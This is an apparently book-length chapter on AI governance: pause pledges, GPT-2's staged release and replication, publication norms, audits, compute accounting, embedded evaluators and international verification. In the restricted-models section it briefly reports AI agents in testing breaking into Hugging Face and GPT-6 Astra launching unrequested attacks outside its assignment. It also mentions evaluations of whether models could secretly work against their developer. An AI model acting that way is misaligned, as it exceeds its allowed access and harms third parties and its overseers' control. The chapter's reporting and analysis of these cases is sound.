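In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had in place. A rewritten policy without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

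Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others carried on, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It also said that a company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the old pledge, it promised to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

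The reasoning is plausible when several developers are close together, but it was just as plausible in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The company had hoped its example would encourage competitors and governments to adopt similar rules, but they hadn't gone far enough. Every other developer could make the same argument, so all of them could keep going while each said it would prefer to stop.

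After dropping the pledge, Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it halted some of its riskier training that summer. But it was no longer obliged to pause, which made its future conduct harder for competitors to predict.

OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's new policy would fit together quite well. OpenAI promised to stop if it was behind, while Anthropic kept open the possibility of pausing if it was well ahead. If OpenAI stopped, Anthropic might gain the lead it needed to slow down. This would work only if the two companies agreed on which was ahead and Anthropic believed OpenAI would keep a promise that it no longer mentions in its principles.

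### What makes a promise last

The profit cap and the pause pledge were easy for the companies to make but became harder to keep as AI improved. Investors who wanted the cap removed could offer billions of dollars, while the public was not represented in those negotiations. State officials, however, had some power over the restructuring and used it to obtain conditions.

One condition was that the OpenAI Foundation appoint, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners critical of the company, records that OpenAI met the deadline with about six weeks to spare by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The campaigners object that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, which is a fair criticism of how little the condition required. Still, OpenAI kept its promise, which was specific, had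 a deadline, and was owed to officials who could take action against the company.

A contract alone doesn't give a promise this kind of protection, because the parties can rewrite it whenever they both want to. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had allowed OpenAI to stop sharing revenue once it reached AGI. In April 2026, as Tech Trenches describes, the companies changed the agreement so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress.

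The same could happen to a windfall clause if the distributor depended on the company for money or appointments. It might give up its claim to a much larger payment in exchange for a smaller one now. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest guarding against misuse of the distributor’s funds by giving an outside organisation a contractual right to monitor the distributor and sue its managers. That right could also cover any decision to release the company from its commitment, so that the company would need the consent of someone it didn’t pay.

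## The staged release of GPT-2 and shared rules on publication

OpenAI also said in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing". Ten months later, on 14 February 2019, it announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of coherent prose. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts on well-covered topics such as Brexit were reasonable. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

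OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a smaller model, less than a tenth the size of the full one, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. As Shevlane explains in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, openly sharing such software is routine and expected in the field.

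OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. It admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that holding it back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. Allan Dafoe, Jeffrey Ding, Brian Tse and Tasha McCauley commented on drafts of the announcement, so people discussing coordination in general also contributed to this attempt at it.

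### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI turned the decision into a plan to publish larger versions one at a time, studying the effects of each before publishing the next, and to share the unpublished versions with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
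| May | 355 million | About 250,000 samples from each model, to help researchers build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing unpublished models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by the full model |

Four universities worked on the August and November release decisions. Cornell studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen kind of text.

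### What the partners found

In one group of readers in a Cornell study, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from the model's outputs, as a propagandist would. Cornell later scored the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

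According to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and began in July 2019 with 125 people for each version of a story about North Korea. They tested the three model sizes on different dates. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two groups of 125 would typically vary by about 0.25 by chance. The difference of 0.19 between the two largest models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap of 0.84 between the medium and full models is probably real.

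OpenAI's reasoning has a weakness that any staged release can share. Each new version looks only slightly more dangerous than the one already public, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved in February.

Detecting machine-written text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. In August OpenAI said that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and its best detector for the full model was about 95% accurate. On a website that receives a million posts a day, 1% of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgment and information about where a post came from.

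The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the model generated synthetic propaganda for all four ideologies. But OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

The delay may have helped prevent misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been worth a spammer's time. OpenAI could not tell which, because nobody could observe what would have happened after a full release in February. One demonstration suggests that the smaller versions were already useful for deception. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal from Idaho, more than half of all the comments the government website received. He then told officials and withdrew the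 comments.

### A student and two master's students

OpenAI could delay the release of its own model, but its technical paper described the method well enough for others to attempt a copy. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained one. The work took him about 200 hours and cost only €600–800 because Google lent him its specialised chips for free. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

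After discussions with OpenAI and others, Leahy decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. His *Addendum* also reported that the copy was much worse than he had thought. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model scored 43.79. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest public version of GPT-2, but thought that someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

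*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post, started an argument over Leahy's motives. One reader suspected that it had been easy for him to withhold the model on principle because it had failed. Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic, a way to establish cooperation as the default before somebody succeeded. Such a symbol can be useful in a Stag Hunt because it reassures the other players. The decision didn't commit him to secrecy permanently, and in 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published several much larger language models.

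On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized version. The start-up Hugging Face had held back its largest model, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the largest version of its own system, Grover. Another start-up, AI21 Labs, had released only a model about the size of those already public. OpenAI said its conversations with other groups were awkward because they involved proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation.

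Within days, a team at Brown University published a full-sized copy of GPT-2. According to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, two master's students with no experience of language modelling did the work, and the computing, which Google again provided, would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students adapted Grover's public code, so the Grover team had helped others build a model of this size despite its caution about its own largest model.

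Gokaslan and colleagues argued that an overwhelming number of people could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They said they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model. By November OpenAI's staged release no longer limited access to models of this size, but the company said it had kept to the original schedule to give the field a complete test case.

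### Was this the unilateralist's curse?

The events closely resemble the curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. With the 16% error rate from the earlier example, the chance that at least one of six independent groups publishes is about 65%. The real groups were not independent because several had talked to OpenAI, which probably explains why none published until August.

But the Brown students could decide to publish without overrating the benefits, because they expected somebody else to publish soon and so thought their own release would add little harm. Every group able to copy GPT-2 could reason the same way, and the prediction would come true as soon as one of them acted on it. Bostrom's advice to defer to the group would have helped only if each group had believed the others would follow it too.

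The unilateralist's curse is a problem only if the step does more harm than good, and nobody has shown that publishing GPT-2 did. If publication was useful on balance, for example because researchers built better detectors, then the students corrected an overly cautious decision. The case therefore shows how easily one group can undo the restraint of others, but provides little evidence of how much damage that does.

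### Precedent or publicity?

People who praised OpenAI mostly cared about the precedent it set. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to make, and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever before. It concluded that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

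Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' efforts to reproduce results. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching organisation fast.ai, was more measured. It made a case for release, which it said had received little thoughtful attention, but did not claim to know what OpenAI should have done. It agreed with OpenAI's supporters that judging misuse requires people from several fields and knowledge of those fields' history.

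Some critics also thought secrecy would serve OpenAI's commercial interests. The timing supported this view, since OpenAI set up its for-profit company less than a month after the announcement. But it published GPT-2 in full that November, which a company protecting a product would be unlikely to do. The suspicion fits GPT-3 better, because in 2020 OpenAI offered that model only through a paid online service, citing both safety and the need for revenue, and never published the weights.

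In 2025 OpenAI said its caution over GPT-2 had suited a world in which AI advances in sudden leaps, and that it no longer saw AI progress that way. Miles Brundage, a former employee who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way", Fortune (2025) reported. He said the gradual release had been an early example of the step-by-step approach that OpenAI now recommended. The 2019 record supports him, since OpenAI released the model in four steps, published what it learned, and repeatedly said that it might be wrong.

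Jack Clark, who was also behind the decision, was more self-critical. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarises an essay in which Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose everything by mistiming it. Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, since governments rarely give back powers. He still stood by the original GPT-2 recommendation that governments monitor the technology.

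Training costs have fallen so far that a permanent ban on publishing GPT-2 would now look absurd. By 2024, as Willison reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, anyone could train the smallest version for about $20. OpenAI was using the staged release as practice for more dangerous models, and practice is safest when the stakes are low. The release still had a downside, because people who remember a false alarm are slower to believe the next warning.

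### Rules for everyone

At the Foresight Institute's June 2019 meeting, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI led a session on publication norms. His colleague Rosie Campbell summarized it in the report by Duettmann and her co-authors. She wrote that the important question was how researchers should handle publication decisions in general, whatever the merits of OpenAI's choice on GPT-2. They could delay publication, keep part of the work private, or share it only with certain groups. Before choosing, they could fill in a short checklist or consult a review board.

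The session also produced proposals for a section on risks in papers and grant applications, and for a "red team" of technical experts, social scientists and even science fiction writers to help researchers imagine what might go wrong. Campbell warned that researchers might treat the section as a formality, that a frank account of the risks could give criminals ideas, and that organisations could claim to be acting responsibly when they were protecting intellectual property.

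Researchers might also fail to foresee how their work would be used. Campbell gave the example of multi-armed bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of several options gives the best results. Their inventors in the last century could hardly have predicted that social media companies would use them to hold people's attention. But she was encouraged that machine learning researchers had changed their publishing habits before, when they abandoned closed journals for free online publication.

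The Partnership on AI had already begun working with OpenAI on a publication project, and in 2021 it issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. The paper recommends that researchers disclose more about their work and discuss its consequences openly. It asks research managers to review risks earlier and praise staff who identify them, and it asks conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. These recommendations would have made a decision like OpenAI's easier to discuss, but they would not have stopped the students at Brown or settled whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2.

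NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, acted sooner. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 went to ethics reviewers and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. The following year it replaced the separate statement with a checklist. A major conference can influence a whole field because researchers need publications for their careers. It has much less influence over companies that have stopped publishing their best work, and researchers may have already posted a model online before reviewers see the paper.

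### Restricted models in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from general sale because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in September were narrower. It sold a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

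| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Full model, data and training code | The whole model | Advanced cyber functions |
| Withheld from | Everyone except research partners | Everyone except selected defenders | Everyone except selected testers |
| Main worry | Fake news, abuse and spam | Attacks on software | Attacks on software |
| Control over those with access | None after publication | Anthropic can end it | OpenAI can end it |

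Controlling access to a model is a large improvement on OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 if criminals had started using it, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer the same day. This protection depends on keeping the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI planned in 2022 to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

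Students can also no longer afford to copy a leading model. The computing alone for a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold costs roughly $140 million, which leaves far fewer groups able to undo a decision to withhold one. With three groups instead of six, the chance that at least one wrongly publishes falls from 65% to 41% in the earlier example. But those few compete directly and can make money by releasing what the others hold back.

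Anthropic's lead in this area was short. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the British AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, performed about as well as Mythos on its cyber tests. The defenders in Project Glasswing had a head start of weeks on some of the flaws, enough to fix a web browser but not the old equipment in a hospital or power station.

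Models with open weights were further behind. In September, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the general-ability index run by Artificial Analysis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Astra had scored 53. The index doesn't measure hacking, so it is only a rough guide to how long the restrictions will keep hacking skills from people who can download a model and remove its safeguards.

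In both 2026 cases, the developer decided who got early access. This gives it power over its customers' security, and outside testers may hesitate to publish bad news if they could lose access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the recipients. Such a board could give access to small organisations and critics whom a company would overlook, and could protect testers who reported unflattering results.

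A board of this kind would still begin its work after the developer had built and tested the model. In 2019 that seemed early enough, because a language model did nothing until somebody used it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still undergoing tests, and restricting customers' access does not prevent an attack that starts in the developer's own tests. The British institute later tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, from The Next Web, reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment.

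## The 2020 report on making developers' claims checkable

The British institute could run those tests only because OpenAI gave it access. Outsiders and competitors usually have to take a developer's word for what it is doing, and agreements tend to fail when nobody can check them. To address this, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended ten ways to give outsiders better evidence. It was the most detailed agenda that people working on coordination shared in this period.

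The report began with a workshop of 35 people in San Francisco in April 2019, including Amanda Askell, Peter Eckersley and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Its subject was at first trust in AI development generally, but the organisers narrowed it to checkable claims, partly because outside reviewers thought the draft covered too much. The final report has 59 authors from 30 institutions, among them OpenAI, Intel, the Partnership on AI and two research divisions of Google.

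Those numbers overstate the agreement. The institutions didn't sign anything, and only the five lead authors necessarily endorsed the whole text. No author listed an affiliation with DeepMind or with any organisation in mainland China, so the report wasn't evidence that OpenAI's closest rival or the other great power accepted its approach.

### What makes a claim checkable

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be false, for which people can produce evidence. By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but a principle such as "we act in society's interests" is too vague to test. The report contrasts this with air travel, where passengers rely on inspectors, laws and engineering standards, and pay little attention to an airline's safety advertising.

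The nuclear and aviation industries separate a claim from the evidence for it and from the argument that connects the two. Suppose a developer claims that thieves can't steal its model. The evidence might be that hired attackers tried for a month and failed. The developer would then have to argue that real thieves would do no better. An auditor should examine this argument most closely, because a government's hackers may have more than a month.

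The ten recommendations fall into three groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Institutional | Outside audits, teams that attack a system to find its flaws, rewards for people who report flaws, shared records of incidents |
| Software | Logs of how a system was built and used, research on how models reach their answers, methods that protect private data |
| Hardware | Secure chips, precise accounting of computing power, computing power for academics |

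OpenAI said in *Improving Verifiability* that it would look to adopt several of the report's ten mechanisms. Brundage and colleagues were modest about what the ten could achieve together. Narrow claims are easier to check, but the public mostly cares about broad ones, such as whether a system is safe.

### Audits and incident reports

An audit lets an outsider check whether a developer did what it said, for example whether it tested a model for dangerous abilities before release. The auditor sees confidential material and publishes a conclusion, so the developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets to competitors. Brundage and colleagues described audits by a body with government-backed powers to punish, by auditors within government, by private expert firms, and by developers themselves, who would publish the results. Because there were no established methods for auditing AI, they called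 for a task force to work out how to do it and who should pay.

Audits fail if the auditor depends on the company's fees or sees only what the company chooses to show. The report suggests that auditors' concern for their reputation helps keep them honest, as in financial accounting. This overstates how well reputation has worked in accounting. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar board for AI.

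Incident reports would let outsiders test a claim that some kind of failure is rare. But a company that reports a failure suffers the embarrassment, while everyone else benefits from the lesson. The 2020 report therefore proposed a neutral organisation that would collect reports in confidence and remove the names. The Partnership on AI had already started a database, which volunteers and contractors filled from public sources.

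An accurate incident record can still mislead, because a company that lists three incidents may have had thirty. A careful company that looks for failures will also report more than a careless one. Brundage and colleagues accepted that something else would have to show that the reports were complete.

### Secure chips and compute accounting

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that isolates a program, so that someone who breaks into the rest of the machine can't read or alter it. A secret key in the hardware can also produce a signature confirming which software is running. With both features, an outsider could check which program had processed some private data. More ambitiously, the same features might show that a model had never left a particular chip, which would reassure two laboratories that wanted to pause but feared theft.

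In 2020 enclaves existed on ordinary processors but not on the specialised chips that developers used for their largest models. Brundage and colleagues cite a test on an ordinary processor where using an enclave made each pass through the training data about 5% slower and cut the model's accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the chip's design, some of which researchers had already disproved. Nvidia has built similar protection into its AI chips since the H100, announced in 2022. But a signature can confirm only which program ran, and that program may still be dangerous.

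Precise accounting of computing power, or "compute", would let an outsider check the size of a project. It could also reveal an undisclosed project, since an auditor might notice that a developer owned far more compute than its declared projects had used. But in 2020 nobody had agreed what to count. Many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a total is hard to interpret unless it specifies the type of operation. The total for a project that starts from an existing model may or may not include the compute used to make that model. Brundage and colleagues asked one or more laboratories to account for a single project in great detail, to see whether a common standard was practical.

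### Checking one claim about compute

Suppose a developer says it trained a model with at most 4 × 10^25 operations, below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. An auditor can estimate the true figure in two ways and then look for computing that neither estimate covers.

One estimate uses the model's design. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the developer's files show 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, uses this rule when no total has been reported and labels the results separately from reported totals.

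The other estimate is calculated from hardware use. Suppose the logs show that 16,000 chips ran for 65 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and averaged 40% of that. Multiplying 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 by the 5.6 million seconds in 65 days again gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The two records agree, but both could leave out some of the work. The auditor therefore compares them with everything the site could have done that quarter, counting one chip working for one day as a chip-day:

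| Use of the site's 20,000 chips over 90 days | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 1,040,000 |
| Answering customers' questions | 500,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 100,000 |
| Unexplained | 160,000 |
| Total available | 1,800,000 |

At the same efficiency, the unexplained chip-days could have supplied another 5.5 × 10^24 operations. If all of them went into this model, the total would be about 4.15 × 10^25, and the developer's claim would be false. The auditor can't confirm the claim until the developer accounts for those chip-days.

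The auditor can use the electricity meter to narrow this down. If a busy chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling, and an idle one draws 0.5, the unexplained chip-days used 5,760 megawatt-hours if the chips were working and 1,920 if they were idle. The difference is about 6% of the site's consumption, which a good meter would register. The auditor couldn't tell from the meter what the chips were working on.

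The figure of half a million chip-days for customers also rests on the developer's own description. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats such declarations as weak evidence by themselves, and explores chips that would count their own operations and record which data they had processed. A log covering a million separate sources would need only about 30 megabytes of storage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing compute-based rule came with an independent technical way to confirm the figures that developers report.

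### What outsiders could check in 2026

Government testing has gone furthest in Britain. In the United States, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which the government would examine leading models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Testers who see a model complete an attack know that it can, but they learn less from a failure, because a better method might have succeeded. The test also doesn't reveal whether the developer is running a more capable version internally.

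In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make safety test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says that testing groups of AI agents adds more sources of variation.

Two American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours. These laws make reporting less embarrassing for a company because its competitors have to report too. Some incidents may still go unreported, because the state mostly depends on companies to notice and disclose them, though California also protects employees who report dangers.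 An earlier draft of the California bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, so the state can punish false statements but has no auditor to detect them.

The voluntary White House accord includes outside audits as one of four layers of oversight, which Kumari describes in *US AI accord*. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and gets faults fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees them.

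This is close to what Brundage and colleagues wanted in 2020, but the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended, but would have no agreed standard for judging whether they were strong enough.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in his September essay, and that Altman also promised, can see much more than an outside tester. By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements, among others:

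| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access close to an employee's |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Scope narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
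| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer study planned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to them in public. METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Not having the architecture could stop METR from making the first calculation in the example above, which needs the number of parameters.

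Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

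OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may still report the refusal.

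Employees may also have become more cautious. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators who depend on frank conversations will find them harder to get after the dismissals.

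Money is another weak point, as the 2020 report anticipated. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits with their own funding are more independent, but they are few and small.

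*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of audit. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues called the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the whole company, and METR's work at Anthropic has some of these features. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Several of them work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would gain from more demand for audits. Their admission about the top levels is more believable because it doesn't serve that interest.

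### Agreements between states

Governments have the same problem with higher stakes. According to an appendix to the 2020 report, states mostly enforce arms control by threatening to do whatever the other side does. If they can't see what the other side is doing, each may assume the worst and build the weapon in secret. States in the early twentieth century wanted limits on submarines, aerial bombing and poison gas, but the limits broke down in wartime. Other limits, such as the ban on blinding lasers, have been more successful.

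Brundage and colleagues thought hardware was the best place to look for a solution. Anyone can easily copy code and data, but chips are physical objects made in factories, so inspectors can count them. This view was more hopeful than the Foresight Institute's 2018 report, though they said it was unclear what such checks would look like or how feasible they would be.

Later research has filled in many of the details. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking that a country's declarations are correct and complete. In the example above, the two matching estimates test whether the declaration is correct, and the table of chip-days tests whether it is complete.

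*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided the inspectors' job into three tasks: making sure that declared chips aren't doing forbidden work, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

The basic tools for checking declared chips already exist. Inspectors could visit sites, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off. Methods for proving what a chip has computed without exposing commercial or military secrets are less mature, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether these methods could cover every older chip.

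New chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An agreement would need the cooperation of the governments that host these companies, but not a worldwide search.

Finding undeclared chips is the hardest part. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but the sites it located held only 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence agencies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect this task to become unworkable first, because if an agreement has to control smaller amounts of computing, a larger number of ordinary buildings could hold them.

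China already has part of the system that an agreement would need. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators there report their computing capacity to the government every quarter. Officials inspect at least a tenth of machine rooms at random and check electricity and traffic meters. Inspecting ten rooms out of 100 would catch at least one false report about 90% of the time if 20 rooms had filed them, but only 10% of the time if one had, so the system is good at finding widespread misreporting. It measures how much computing power a region has, but inspectors checking an agreement on training would also need to know what people were using it for.

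Some of the best reasons for scepticism come from people who favour verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a limit on large training runs an imprecise way to reduce risk, and says states may later have to cover further training and everyday use too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would make undeclared chips harder to find. A limit on only the largest runs looks checkable with present tools, but it would need revising within a few years.

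The political objection is even stronger. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out law, commerce and sovereignty. Their last resort, switching everything off, would work on any chip, but a government would have to let foreign inspectors stay inside data centres that might also serve its army. Few governments have accepted inspections this intrusive, even for nuclear weapons.

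Verification also has to be quick, because the threat to resume one's own programme deters cheating only if the other side finds out in time to respond. The training run in the example took 65 days, so with quarterly reports, inspectors might not learn of it until the model was finished.

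## Contacts between the United States and China

Inspectors could check an international limit on AI only if the United States and China let them in. In May 2019 the economist Scott Stern observed that seven of the world's eight largest companies were heavily involved in AI and were concentrated in these two countries. Both states also have nuclear weapons and see each other as military rivals, so safety strategists feared that an AI race between them might cause a war as well as an accident. Europe has not become a third contender since then. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5% and European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the leaders.

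The strategists in Oxford and San Francisco knew much less about AI in China than about AI in the United States. Few of them read Chinese, and many English-language accounts relied heavily on one government document.

### The 2017 plan

That document was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017. It gave targets for three dates:

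| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the leading countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some areas | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council's plan called for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment methods by 2025, and for international cooperation on rules, though many American readers took it as the announcement of a race. The plan also told civilian and military researchers to share their advances. American officials later cited this policy, known as military-civil fusion, as a reason to distrust technical exchange with China.

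The sums in the table are targets for the size of an industry, but people often mistook them for government spending. The Foresight Institute probably made this mistake in a 2018 report, which said China had committed $150 billion to AI, about the value of a trillion yuan in 2017. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that the Chinese government was spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research, the same order of magnitude as the American government.

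### Ding's correction

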